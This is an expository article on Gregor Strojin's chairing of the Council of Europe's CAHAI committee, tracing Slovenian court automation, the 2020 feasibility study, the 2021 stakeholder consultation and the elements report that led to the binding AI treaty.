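# Gregor Strojin and the Council of Europe committee that prepared the AI treaty

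## Gregor Strojin, his work on AI in courts, and the committee he chaired

Gregor Strojin is a Slovenian jurist who chaired the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) from 2019 to 2021. The Council of Europe is a Strasbourg-based human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. CAHAI examined whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), then negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty meant to keep AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation's ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and the Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international instrument in the field. Strojin matters to AI governance mainly because he chaired the committee that did the preparatory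 work for the treaty.

Gregor Strojin came to the committee from court administration. According to the biographical note *Gregor Strojin* on the OECD's AI policy site, he holds a master's degree in international and comparative law, specialises in information technology and intellectual property, and has worked at the Supreme Court of Slovenia since 2002. In 2018 he became State Secretary at the Ministry of Justice, the rank below the minister. CAHAI elected him chair in 2019. By June 2021 he was adviser to the president of the Supreme Court, according to the participant list in the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) of a CAHAI working group. He later served as vice-chair of CAI.

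According to Deloitte's profile *Gregor Strojin*, still online in August 2026, he is a local partner with Deloitte Legal Reff in Slovenia, where he leads Deloitte Legal's Central European centre for AI regulation. The centre works on governance, compliance and AI literacy. Deloitte also says he worked on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI and was involved in the EU's AI Act throughout its development.

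### From court automation to AI

In the 2000s the backlog in Slovenian courts was bad enough to count as a human rights problem. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the country in *Lukenda v. Slovenia* in October 2005, and that December the state adopted a project named after the case to reduce the backlog, according to the Council of Europe's overview of Slovenian justice. Unpaid bills made up a large part of the caseload. Even when nobody disputed an invoice, the creditor had to go through a paper procedure at a local court.

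The Supreme Court's remedy was a central automated system, known by its Slovenian abbreviation, COVL, which began operating in 2008. Creditors file claims electronically, using fixed fields instead of free text, and a single office has jurisdiction over the whole country. The reformers also changed the law to cut formalities and make it easier to identify a debtor's assets. Average decision times fell from six months to two days. The legal scholar Marko Bratković attributes this to the combination of centralisation, full digitalisation and procedural redesign. COVL received a special mention at the 2010 Crystal Scales of Justice prize. The courts also built a data warehouse and performance dashboards for court presidents, two of the projects covered in *E‐Justice in Slovenia* (2015).

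None of this needed machine learning. COVL is an older kind of automation, and its speed came from standard forms and a simpler procedure. The OECD note credits Strojin with contributions to "many acclaimed projects" at the court but doesn't list them, so his exact part in COVL is unclear, though he has written about its design. The note also lists his interests as the human rights implications of technology and the use of technology to improve the effectiveness and quality of justice and access to it. Those two interests would have been closely connected at the court, where delays had violated people's rights and automation helped reduce them.

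### The CEPEJ Charter and its five principles

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), the Council of Europe body that works on how courts function, took up AI before CAHAI existed. In December 2018 it adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, the first European text of its kind according to the Council of Europe's *CEPEJ European Ethical Charter on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)*. CEPEJ held that AI can improve the efficiency and quality of justice if those who introduce it act responsibly and respect fundamental rights. It addressed the Charter to the legal-technology companies and public bodies that design the tools and to the lawmakers who regulate them. The Charter is soft law, so it does not legally bind courts or vendors.

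It is unclear how much Strojin contributed to the Charter. Deloitte states that he "worked on" it but gives no detail. The Council of Europe's *Awareness-raising and implementation of the European Ethical Charter* names many of the people who presented the Charter at conferences in 2018 and 2019, but not Strojin. He could have helped draft it without presenting it, so the omission is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to read the Charter as a statement of his views.

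Digital Watch's *European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in judicial systems* lists the five principles: respect for fundamental rights; non-discrimination; quality and security; transparency, impartiality and fairness; and "under user control". These principles are abstract and make more sense alongside actual or proposed uses of AI in court. Several such uses appear in a collection of essays on law and AI, edited by Aleš Završnik and Katja Simončič and published in Sarajevo in 2023. Strojin wrote the opening chapter.

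On fundamental rights, one contributor, Ana Babnik, asks whether algorithms could deal with petty crime, which clogs prosecutors' offices and courts. This could give people a faster trial, which is also a right. But Vidaković reports in *Prikaz knjige*, a 2024 review of the collection, that full automation would require the people involved to expressly give up their right to appeal. Babnik would leave the final decision to a human being.

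Non-discrimination matters most for tools that learn from old cases. Pripor v1.0, an experimental Slovenian program whose name means "detention", estimates whether a suspect is likely to reoffend, which is one of the grounds for holding someone before trial. If judges in the past detained members of one group more readily, a program that learns from their files can reproduce that pattern. Leaving ethnicity out of the data does not prevent this, because an address or a work history can carry much the same information.

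The same program shows why quality matters. Its developers measured its accuracy on a sample of 500 case files at between 77 and 85 per cent, according to Željko (2023), in *Aleš Završnik i Katja Simončič (ur.), Pravo i umjetna inteligencija*, another review of the book. That means 15 to 23 wrong assessments in every hundred, and the figure does not distinguish between keeping a harmless suspect in custody and releasing a dangerous one. A court would want to know the rate of each error before using the program. *AI in the Judiciary* (2025), from Croatia's Ministry of Justice, describes a Council of Europe workshop in Ptuj where Slovenian judges discussed AI for publishing court decisions. The security risk in this more everyday use is that the software misses a name that should be removed before a judgment goes online.

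The standard example of the transparency problem is the American case *State v. Loomis*, in which a convicted man unsuccessfully challenged a sentence that a court had reached with the help of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not examine how the program had scored him. Ljubiša Metikoš, whose dissertation is the subject of D-ITP's *AI in court* (2026), argues that a system must be explainable so that citizens can contest decisions. Disclosing a system's method may not be enough for that. In a chapter of the collection, Jan Čejvanovič points out that even the programmers of a neural network may be unable to explain a particular result, in which case an expert witness has nothing useful to tell the defence.

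The last principle, user control, means ruling out a prescriptive approach and keeping users informed and in charge of their choices, according to the Council of Europe (2018) announcement. A judge must be free to disregard the program. Vidaković doubts that judges would use this freedom in practice. He finds it hard to imagine a judge going against a system that is right 75 per cent of the time, and the better such systems become, the less they will be mere aids, whatever the law calls them. This seems the most serious difficulty of the five. A judge who makes a mistake by overruling the program is more exposed than one who makes a mistake by following it, and an ethics charter cannot do much about that.

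Strojin has put little on record, in Slovenian or English, about how judges should use AI. His chapter in the collection is about international regulation, and other authors wrote the chapters on criminal procedure. His October 2023 paper to a congress of Slovenian lawyers (Strojin, 2023, *Izzivi nastajajočih pravnih instrumentov Evropske unije in Sveta Evrope*) covers Europe's move from non-binding to binding instruments. At a Ljubljana conference in June 2024, he contributed to the panel on Council of Europe and EU law but not to the separate panel on fair trial (proceedings in Sancin, Kovič Dine and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). CAHAI's feasibility study discusses the rule of law, but it is the committee's text rather than his own.

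Strojin has written about instruments like the Charter. Željko quotes his chapter on the fragmentation, in both content and number, of the Council of Europe's AI texts. Most of these texts are non-binding, and a treaty was the obvious alternative.

### How the Council of Europe makes a treaty

Since its founding in 1949, the Council of Europe has produced about 200 treaties, which it calls conventions, on subjects from data protection to cybercrime, according to Swiss Cyber Storm's *AI and Human Rights*. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, decides whether to start one. It gives written terms of reference to a committee of government experts, who negotiate a draft. The Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, gives an opinion. The ministers then adopt the text and open it for signature.

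At that point the convention still binds no state, because a state takes on the obligations only when it ratifies, and it may decide never to. States outside Europe can join many of the Council's conventions, which is why countries such as Canada, Japan and the United States took part in the AI talks.

The European Union, by contrast, has a legislature, and its regulations apply in every member state without ratification. In June 2021 Claudia Luciani, a Council of Europe director, told a CAHAI working group that the EU's proposed AI regulation was based on the internal market and the protection of personal data, while the Council of Europe could add value on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. She called the two efforts complementary, which is a fair description because the EU can enforce its rules more firmly and a convention can include countries outside the EU.

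A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and general obligations and lets each party choose the laws and measures to meet them. More detailed rules can follow in national law or later protocols. The Council of Europe had already used this form in 1995 to protect national minorities. It helps states with very different legal systems agree on a text, but it makes breaches harder to identify because two countries can do quite different things and both claim to comply. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the AI convention can be understood only in light of its negotiation within the Council of Europe, which affected how it covers public authorities and private actors.

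### CAHAI's mandate, members and working groups

The Committee of Ministers gave CAHAI its mandate on 11 September 2019. Strojin (2021) reproduced the main task in *AI Regulation*, a set of slides for a conference in Bled. CAHAI was to examine, through broad consultations, whether a legal framework for the development, design and application of AI was feasible and what it might contain. The ministers wanted any such framework to build on the Council of Europe's own standards for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They also told the committee to take account of existing international law and work under way elsewhere, and to consider gender, social cohesion and the rights of people with disabilities.

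The wording is "legal framework", without the word "binding". CAHAI therefore also had to work out whether to recommend a treaty, more soft law or a mix of the two, and it had no authority to negotiate a treaty itself.

The governments of all 47 member states, which then included Russia, sent representatives with expertise in digital governance and the legal side of AI. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI* overview also lists six observer states: Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. The EU, the UN, the OECD and the security organisation OSCE took part, as did other Council of Europe bodies. Companies and business associations could attend if they had exchanged letters with the Council of Europe under its partnership with digital businesses. Civil society groups and research institutions needed CAHAI's approval to become observers. Global Partners Digital (2024) received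 that approval, pressed for strong human rights protection and later observed CAI too.

CAHAI's plenary was too large to draft easily, so the committee did much of its detailed work in three groups. The Policy Development Group first met in September 2020 and by 2021 was preparing papers on human rights impact assessment and on AI in the public sector. The Consultations and Outreach Group started in October 2020 and ran the public consultation. One of its co-chairs was Andrey Neznamov, who handled AI regulation at the Russian bank Sberbank. The Legal Frameworks Group began in February 2021, after the feasibility study was finished, and worked on the possible content of a legal instrument. One of its co-chairs was Peggy Valcke, a law professor at KU Leuven and CAHAI's vice-chair.

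CAHAI produced two main documents, a feasibility study and "Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence". It adopted the study on 17 December 2020, and the ministers' deputies had it on their agenda for 31 March 2021 (Council of Europe, *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) b. Feasibility Study*, 2021). The second document came out of CAHAI's last plenary, which ended on 2 December 2021. CAHAI completed its mandate the next day (Council of Europe, 2024).

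Strojin's powers as chair were fairly modest. He ran the meetings and headed the nine-member Bureau, which met between plenaries. Only the plenary could adopt a text, and it could not turn that text into a treaty. The June 2021 minutes of the outreach group illustrate the job. Strojin opened the meeting, praised the response to the consultation and thanked a departing co-chair. He also reported that foreign ministers, meeting in Hamburg in May, had reaffirmed the aim of a binding instrument covering AI in all fields. Because the minutes paraphrase his report of the ministers' position, the passage is poor evidence of his own view. Neznamov later reminded the group that the Legal Frameworks Group would choose which issues to develop and the Committee of Ministers would decide what to do with the result.

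## The 2020 feasibility study and its case for new law

CAHAI adopted its feasibility study on 17 December 2020, at the end of a three-day online plenary with more than 200 participants (Council of Europe, *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI*, 2020). Delegates adopted it unanimously and re-elected Strojin as chair by acclamation at the same meeting (Council of Europe, *Abridged Meeting Report*, 2020).

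The Council of Europe's 56-page *Feasibility Study* (2020) contains the committee's answer to the question in its mandate. CAHAI concluded that existing law covers the risks of AI only in part, and that a treaty could cover much of the rest if more detailed rules for particular sectors accompanied it. According to the minutes in the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021), Strojin reminded delegates that the study was a policy document and not a draft of the treaty.

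### The evidence

Much of the evidence came from three reports by outside experts, who presented them to the plenary in July 2020. Catelijne Muller, president of the Alliance for Artificial Intelligence (ALLAI), covered AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020), she urged delegates to begin with "Question Zero": whether anyone really wants a particular application that puts rights at risk. She considered existing protection of fundamental rights robust but not fully fit for purpose.

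Alessandro Mantelero of the Politecnico di Torino reviewed legal instruments in the four fields of data protection, health, democracy and justice. He recommended a binding instrument with general principles and some specific provisions, plus non-binding rules for individual sectors. Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital rights group, endorsed his view in its comments on the draft chapter about legal options. In December, CAHAI reached nearly the same conclusion as Mantelero, who had made his recommendation before the working group that prepared the study first met.

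Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich reviewed 116 documents on ethical AI, mostly from Europe, North America and Asia. The documents shared many principles, including transparency, justice and privacy, but differed sharply over what to do in practice. Transparency appeared most often, but it was unclear whether this meant publishing source code, opening training data to auditors or something else. Only just over half of the documents mentioned human rights. CAHAI also cited work by Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, on international agreement about unacceptable uses of AI and on the limits of a human rights approach.

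For national law, the committee relied on a questionnaire answered by its own members, observers and participants up to the end of September 2020. Thirty member states had AI strategies or policies. Only four had specific legal frameworks, on matters such as the testing of self-driving cars, and two more were preparing rules on recruitment and on automated decisions by public authorities. Seven national strategies stressed developing AI in line with ethical requirements and human rights standards. Far more governments were promoting AI than legislating for it, but this is weaker evidence that people lacked protection, because a country without an AI statute still has its data protection, equality and liability law.

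### What counts as AI, and why it might need its own rules

CAHAI used "AI" as a blanket term for computer applications with abilities commonly associated with human intelligence, without settling on a definition. It agreed on a technologically neutral approach, in which the same rules apply whatever technique a system uses. A German speaker said at the plenary that the aim was to regulate AI's effects on the Council of Europe's standards, not the technology itself, according to the unofficial notes in Istanbul Bilgi University's *CAHAI 3rd Plenary Meeting* (2020).

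The committee feared that a precise technical definition would soon be out of date and that countries would interpret a vague one differently. It also had a precedent in the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine, which does not define its subject either. According to a footnote, a few members still wanted a clearer boundary. Japan pointed out at the plenary that it is difficult to regulate something one cannot define.

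In the committee's view, AI differs from other technologies in its scale, its opacity and its capacity to learn from its own results. When a system handles millions of cases, even an error rate close to zero can harm thousands of people. A program that makes one error in every thousand benefit claims will get 5,000 wrong if it processes five million. Opacity makes it hard to find the cause of a wrong result, and it can also be hard to work out who is responsible because many companies and agencies may have contributed to the system.

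A biased system can get worse when it learns from its own results. If a program recommends pre-trial detention too often for one group and judges follow its recommendations, their decisions go into the case files. When developers retrain the program on those files, the original bias looks like settled practice.

CAHAI's definition of AI is wider than this argument because it expressly included rule-based systems. Slovenia's automated system for debt claims would therefore probably count as AI, but it involves no machine learning, and scale is the only one of the three features that clearly applies to it. The committee addressed this with a risk-based approach, under which a system that poses no risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law needs no additional rules. Governments would consider how severe, likely, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether using AI is riskier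 than not using it. The comparison with not using AI matters for courts with backlogs like Slovenia's.

CAHAI also suggested "red lines", meaning bans or moratoriums on certain uses of AI. The candidates included covert manipulation and remote biometric recognition that could lead to mass surveillance. Russia objected that AI has too many applications for simple red lines and wanted a risk assessment in each context instead, but most delegations accepted the idea of red lines.

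### The gap argument

CAHAI accepted that human rights law, including the European Convention on Human Rights, already applies to AI because it applies regardless of technology. But the committee complained that lawmakers had adopted most of the relevant instruments before AI came into wide use. The study gives the example of an online shop whose software finds that users of a certain web browser will pay more. If the shop charges them more, discrimination law doesn't help them, because choice of browser is not a protected characteristic like sex or ethnicity.

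The existing rules are also scattered across many instruments, which makes them hard to apply consistently and leaves people with uneven protection. Ethics codes deal with AI more directly, but they work only if companies and public bodies choose to follow them. From this the committee arrived at several specific gaps:

- Existing rights are very general. The right to a fair trial, for example, does not expressly include a right to examine evidence that an AI system produced.
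- The law does not expressly guarantee human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and explainability.
- Existing instruments pay too little attention to whether a system actually works and whether the people who build and run it are qualified.
- A person can go to court over a breach of their own rights, but remedies for damage to elections, democratic institutions or the legal system are underdeveloped.
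- Developers and users lack predictable rules, which could hold back useful innovation.
- Countries lack common norms for systems that operate across borders. This is a particular problem for small states, which depend heavily on their neighbours' rules.

The case is most convincing on transparency and human oversight, because there the committee could cite the wording of existing law. Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, gives people some protection against significant decisions made by a machine alone. But it covers only the processing of personal data, and a system can also harm people through other data. The protection may also disappear if an official, even one without the time or information to disagree, glances at the result before approving it.

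The claim about innovation has much less support. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights had found that developers and users of AI were often unsure which laws applied to them, but CAHAI cited no evidence that this uncertainty was holding back innovation. Elsewhere in the study, it warned that rigid rules could also hold it back. CAHAI also took the low number of complaints and court cases as a sign that bias goes undetected. That is plausible with opaque systems, but one would also expect few complaints if there were little bias.

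The study's case that existing law had gaps rested partly on a larger assumption, that judges would not fill them. The European Court of Human Rights had no case law specifically on AI in 2020, so nobody knew how far it would extend existing rights to the new problems. The committee itself thought the court might well read some of the proposed rights into the Convention.

The Netherlands, Sweden and Israel told the plenary that the gap analysis was unclear and should be more thorough. Canada asked for a deeper study of the risks and of how current law addresses them. Switzerland thought the chapter was reasonably good for its length.

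These doubts are hard to find in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*, the plain-language guide that the Alan Turing Institute produced with the Council of Europe. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) summarise the study as finding current rules inadequate and add: "A new legal framework is needed." CAHAI had written more cautiously that existing instruments do not always provide adequate safeguards. David Leslie, the guide's lead author, had recently joined CAHAI's Bureau, though the guide carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect official policy.

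### Nine principles, with rights and obligations

To fill the gaps, CAHAI proposed nine principles, drawing on the ethics codes and human rights law. For each, it listed rights that people could invoke and obligations for states. The obligations fall on states because they are the parties to a treaty. States would then have to impose requirements on companies through national law. The table gives examples from much longer lists.

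| Principle | Rights for people | Obligations for states |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | To know that one is dealing with an AI system, and to refuse if it could harm one's dignity | Reserve tasks for humans where a machine would violate dignity |
| Prevention of harm | To life and to physical and mental integrity | Ensure that developers meet safety, security and robustness requirements |
| Freedom and autonomy | To challenge an AI-informed decision and have a person review it | Require human oversight suited to the risk |
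| Non-discrimination, gender equality, fairness and diversity | To equal treatment, including where several grounds of discrimination combine | Have publicly purchased systems independently audited for discrimination before use |
| Transparency and explainability | To learn promptly that AI played a part in a significant decision, and to get a meaningful explanation | Require documentation that makes risky systems traceable and auditable |
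| Data protection and privacy | To respect for private life and protection of personal data | Protect people from AI-driven mass surveillance |
| Accountability and responsibility | To an effective remedy for unjust harm | Set up public oversight and make sure authorities can audit private systems |
| Democracy | To free elections and diverse information, without manipulation | Counter the use of AI for unlawful interference in elections |
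| Rule of law | To a fair trial, including insight into AI-informed decisions | Keep AI from interfering with judges' independence and power to decide |

The European Convention on Human Rights already protects some of these rights, including the rights to life, private life, a fair trial and a remedy. Others go further, such as a right to stay out of individual profiling even when it involves no personal data. The Netherlands and Sweden complained that the chapter did not clearly separate existing rights from new ones. The Netherlands also wanted any new right to be necessary, useful and proportionate to its goal, and the adopted text contains that test in almost the same words. Russia wanted the whole chapter in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text that negotiators have not agreed, so that it would not bind the Legal Frameworks Group.

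### An example: a tool that assists a judge

Some programs estimate for a judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. CAHAI was concerned that they may rely on characteristics the defendant shares with other people, such as address, income, debts or nationality, although a sentence should fit the individual. As in *Loomis*, the defence may also be unable to find out what produced the score.

Both problems concern the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. This right includes an independent and impartial court and equality of arms, the principle that neither side may be at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case. A prosecutor who can rely on a score that the defence cannot examine has an unfair advantage. But Article 6 does not mention software, so judges may disagree about whether it includes a right to examine the program. The study cites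 a related case, *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), about the defence's access to a mass of data in which prosecutors had used statistical techniques to find incriminating evidence.

CAHAI proposed stating the right explicitly. Defendants would be able to see and challenge an AI-informed decision and have a human review it. Where relevant, the parties would receive the training and testing data, an understandable account of how the program reached its result, and details of how the court had interpreted and used it. The state would have to check such programs thoroughly, provide for external audits, tell people about AI's role in their case, and ensure that the judge still made the decision. National security and intellectual property could limit what the parties see.

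Making sure that the judge really decides is harder. The committee required a reviewer who can override the system and is free from time pressure and the habit of trusting the machine. A footnote adds that, where feasible, the reviewer should not know the system's decision. This is a more concrete safeguard against deference than a general promise of human control, but it fits badly with a tool meant to assist, since a judge who never sees the output gets no help from it. It might work to have the judge record a provisional decision before seeing the score.

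CAHAI acknowledged that it is not always possible to explain why a system produced a particular output, and proposed auditability as the fallback. An audit can establish that a program is accurate and fair across thousands of cases, but it does not show why a particular defendant received a high score, which the defendant would need to know to contest the score.

### Comparing the legal options

A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would have been the strongest statement of commitment. It would have created AI-related rights without waiting for a suitable case to reach the Strasbourg court, and spared the judges criticism for reading too much into the Convention. But a protocol is the wrong place for detailed requirements, and it binds only the states that ratify it. The court also has more cases than it can easily handle and may lack the technical knowledge to decide cases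 about AI.

Amending existing treaties would make use of working institutions, such as national data protection authorities, which could take on AI as well. However, Convention 108+ is about individuals and personal data, and the Budapest Convention is about cybercrime, so states would have to amend several treaties to cover the field. They had agreed on Convention 108+ only in 2018, and it was not yet in force. CAHAI considered combining amendments with a human rights protocol to provide both general rights and a network of authorities, but the process would still be slow.

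With a new convention, states could deal with AI comprehensively and harmonise their rules. Countries outside the Council of Europe could join, as they had joined the original Convention 108 (55 parties) and the Budapest Convention (64). The committee worried that it might be too early for detailed obligations. States might refuse to sign a rigid text, or a widely adopted one might stifle research. A framework convention would reduce that risk because it is looser. But people could not rely on its rights directly, because each state would first have to pass its own legislation. Any later protocols would also need ratification.

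Soft law is quick to adopt and easy to revise, and it can appeal to states and companies that would resist a treaty. CAHAI considered it useful for guiding particular sectors but insufficient by itself, because voluntary approaches lack effective enforcement and accountability.

The committee therefore recommended combining a binding horizontal instrument, which would set out common principles, with further binding or non-binding instruments for individual sectors. It left open whether the main instrument should be a convention or a framework convention, but said the text should not be overly prescriptive, which points towards the framework form.

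This is a sensible division of labour, but CAHAI judged ethics codes more harshly than treaties. It faulted the codes for depending on goodwill, but a treaty depends on goodwill too until a state ratifies it. CAHAI conceded in a footnote that mandatory rules are effective only if enough states join. Once a state has ratified a treaty, though, it can no longer treat the rules as optional. How much that helps depends on the content of the rules, and the Netherlands argued at the plenary that an instrument's effectiveness is separate from its legal status. Germany replied that effectiveness and legal certainty are linked.

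### Checking compliance

CAHAI proposed checks at two levels. Within each country, the options were human rights impact assessments, certification, independent audits, automated monitoring and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new technology under real conditions). Governments would decide which of these to make mandatory. The committee wanted systems assessed before they go into use and at intervals afterwards, because the systems and their uses change. It also warned that companies should not be able to use a certificate to avoid liability.

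At the international level, a committee of the parties or a group of independent experts could monitor how states apply the treaty, and an observatory could track the effects of AI on society. CAHAI recommended that the treaty include some such mechanism but considered it premature to choose one. Protection could remain as uneven as CAHAI had found it if the treaty sets only broad principles, each government chooses its own checks, and the international body is too weak to notice and object. In the study, CAHAI mentioned the danger of diverging approaches and proposed cooperation between states to address it.

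### What the committee asked the ministers to do

The dispute over the gap analysis was also about whether the study should favour a binding instrument. The Netherlands, Russia, Sweden and Israel wanted a conclusion that did not promote one type of instrument over another, and Japan urged careful consideration before any step towards a binding one. But Rik Daems, president of the Parliamentary Assembly, which had called for a binding instrument in October, told the plenary that self-regulation was not enough.

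The adopted wording is cautious enough that a government with doubts about a treaty could vote for it. An appropriate framework "will likely consist" of binding and non-binding instruments, and CAHAI invited the Committee of Ministers to let it work on specific elements, which "could include" a binding instrument. The unanimous adoption is therefore not evidence that every member state wanted a treaty.

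Observers from civil society and business had commented on the drafts, but the broad consultation that CAHAI's mandate called for had not yet taken place. The study's chapter "Main conclusions of the multi-stakeholder consultations" is a single paragraph about plans for 2021.

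## The 2021 consultation and the final report on treaty elements

According to the Council of Europe's minutes, Strojin told the Legal Frameworks Group in April 2021 that the Committee of Ministers had taken note of the feasibility study that spring. He said the Committee had also instructed CAHAI, as CAHAI itself had proposed, to concentrate on specific elements of a legal framework, possibly including a binding instrument.

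The foreign ministers gave the work priority at their Hamburg session on 21 May, but accounts differ on how firmly they wanted a treaty. Strojin told the outreach group in June that they had reaffirmed the aim of a binding instrument. In September Jan Kleijssen, the Council of Europe's director for the information society, said only that the framework would "possibly" take that form, according to the organisation's record of his remarks. Kleijssen's account is safer to rely on because he was describing the decision itself, while Strojin was summing up its direction.

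### Who answered the consultation

CAHAI opened its consultation on 30 March 2021 and closed it on 9 May, ten days later than first planned. It wanted to hear from institutions, not individuals, according to the Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*. The questionnaire took up to 90 minutes and covered the definition of AI, its opportunities and risks, gaps in existing law, possible new rules and ways of checking compliance. Many respondents complained that the format was too rigid.

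CAHAI received 260 replies to the consultation, 234 of them from organisations based in Europe, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021). The CAHAI secretariat prepared the analysis in June with help from an outside expert, Marc-Antoine Dilhac. The secretariat counted 49 "state-based respondents" but did not explain why 28 per cent of respondents, or about 73, placed themselves in government and public administration. Civil society made up 31 per cent, academia 20 per cent and business 19 per cent. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (N to Z)* (2021) includes replies from Hungary's food safety office and a nuclear research university in Moscow.

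These organisations chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure public opinion, or even opinion among institutions generally. Some replies may also not have been independent of each other. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2021) published a guide with model answers for like-minded groups. One of its legal advisers, Francesca Fanucci, also attended the Legal Frameworks Group on behalf of the Council of Europe's conference of international NGOs. This is ordinary campaigning, but it makes a large majority in the results weaker evidence of broad support.

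The replies also varied in how closely they dealt with human rights. The secretariat noticed that many respondents praised AI in medicine or climate forecasting without explaining what it had to do with rights. Global Partners Digital (2021) did explain the connection, linking better health care to the right to health in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and environmental forecasting to the Strasbourg court's case law on how environmental dangers can undermine Convention rights.

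### What the respondents wanted

Most respondents had little faith in self-regulation or in the existing rules. The table combines full and partial agreement with each statement, and does the same for disagreement.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing legal instruments are sufficient to regulate AI | 10% | 74% | 15% |
| Self-regulation by companies is sufficient | 6% | 85% | 8% |
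| Self-regulation is more efficient than government regulation | 12% | 76% | 12% |
| People should have a right to a meaningful explanation of algorithmic decisions | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| A human judge should review any AI decision in court proceedings | 93% | 3% | 3% |
| Facial recognition in public spaces should be prohibited | 53% | 25% | 22% |

The secretariat concluded that stakeholders "overwhelmingly" supported a binding instrument and put support at 74 per cent. That figure appears to come from the question about whether existing instruments are sufficient. A respondent could answer no and still prefer better guidelines to a treaty, and respondents were not asked directly whether the Council of Europe should write one.

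Three questions about risk provide better evidence. For systems likely to do serious harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, 52 per cent of respondents wanted binding law and another 40 per cent wanted a ban or moratorium. Where the harm was likely but minor, 58 per cent wanted binding law and 28 per cent wanted self-regulation. But the questions did not distinguish national from international law, so the answers show strong support for legislation and only indirect support for a treaty.

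Respondents could choose up to five principles that justified regulation. Human dignity received the most votes, with 182. Privacy and data protection received 180, and non-discrimination received 155.

Respondents worried most about the use of AI in justice. Of the 260 who replied, 140 listed justice among the three areas where AI posed the highest risk, and 163 among the three that most needed a binding instrument. Only nine counted predicting reoffending among the uses of AI with the most potential to protect rights, while 82 put it among the most dangerous. Some respondents from the legal professions proposed that judges never delegate their decisions to an AI tool and that the parties have a reasonable time to contest its results.

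Facial recognition divided respondents most. The outreach group decided in June that there was no clear majority for or against a ban, though supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. The disagreement was partly between sectors. Civil society respondents used the word "surveillance" almost 200 times in their comments, public bodies just under 20 times and businesses barely ten. Respondents agreed much more on a weaker safeguard, with 82 per cent wanting a person to check a facial recognition result before anyone used it in a way that affected someone's freedom, for example in an arrest.

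According to the Council of Europe, CAHAI's July plenary took note of the consultation results and told both drafting groups to take them into account. The results did not bind CAHAI.

### How the Legal Frameworks Group drafted its text

The Legal Frameworks Group had divided its work among seven sub-groups in February. Five covered scope and basic principles, human dignity and freedom, non-discrimination, democracy and the rule of law, and accountability and transparency. The other two started after April. Spain and Turkey led the one on red lines, and Russia and the United Kingdom led the one on compliance and cooperation.

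The secretariat merged the work of the first five into a set of "model provisions", worded like the articles of a treaty. This mock-up was meant to show delegates how the pieces might fit together, not to be negotiated. The group then had the secretariat write a different paper describing the chosen elements without putting them in legal form. According to the minutes, Strojin told the group in September that this paper could be no more than a "grocery list" for the Committee of Ministers.

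The list still required political decisions. In *Progress Report*, Valcke and Villa (2021) asked the plenary for guidance on six of them. Riccardo Villa, of the Italian foreign ministry, co-chaired the group with Valcke. The group had already ruled out requiring states to make developers and users criminally responsible, but several other disputes continued into the autumn.

The hardest issue concerned "dual use" systems, which have both military and civilian purposes. The Council of Europe (2021) recorded that some delegations at the July plenary wanted to leave such systems out because the two uses are difficult to separate. Others wanted to cover the civilian uses so that nobody could evade the treaty by citing a military use. In November, some delegations still thought the Committee of Ministers should decide.

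In September, members agreed to list criteria for bans but no concrete examples. In November they added two examples, certain uses of biometrics and social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or characteristics). Some members objected to banning research, so the group chose softer wording for research than for applications.

Some members also wanted to reverse the burden of proof in civil liability cases, so that the company would have to show that its system had not caused the harm. Others disagreed, and the group left the matter open. The group also weakened the role of the future committee of the parties, which would now "support" the treaty rather than "oversee" it, because nobody had yet settled that committee's powers.

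Strojin is recorded as speaking on substance only a few times. At the November meeting, he urged the group to consider the sustainability of AI while the Glasgow climate summit was under way. When one delegation wanted to replace "gender equality" with "equality between men and women", he and the secretariat replied that the Council of Europe uses "gender equality" widely, including in CAHAI's mandate.

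Russia had the most objections. In October, the Policy Development Group approved its chapters on impact assessment and on AI in the public sector. Russia then told the secretariat that it could not support approving the impact assessment chapter or including the public sector chapter. The Council of Europe's November minutes do not give reasons for this, but they list other Russian reservations on dual use, red lines, sustainability and the independence of national supervisors. On the last point, Russia objected when the group deleted "functional" before "independence".

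CAHAI adopted the document with both chapters at its final plenary, from 30 November to 2 December. The Council of Europe's announcement, *The CAHAI held its 6th and final plenary meeting* (2021), does not mention Russia, so it is unclear whether Russia withdrew its objection or did not block adoption despite it. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, before CAI began negotiating the treaty.

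### What the elements report contains

The elements report is ten pages long and much firmer about a treaty than the cautiously worded feasibility study. In the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), CAHAI recommended that the framework "should take the form of a legally binding transversal instrument", meaning a treaty covering AI in all fields. None of the Russian reservations in the November minutes concerned this recommendation.

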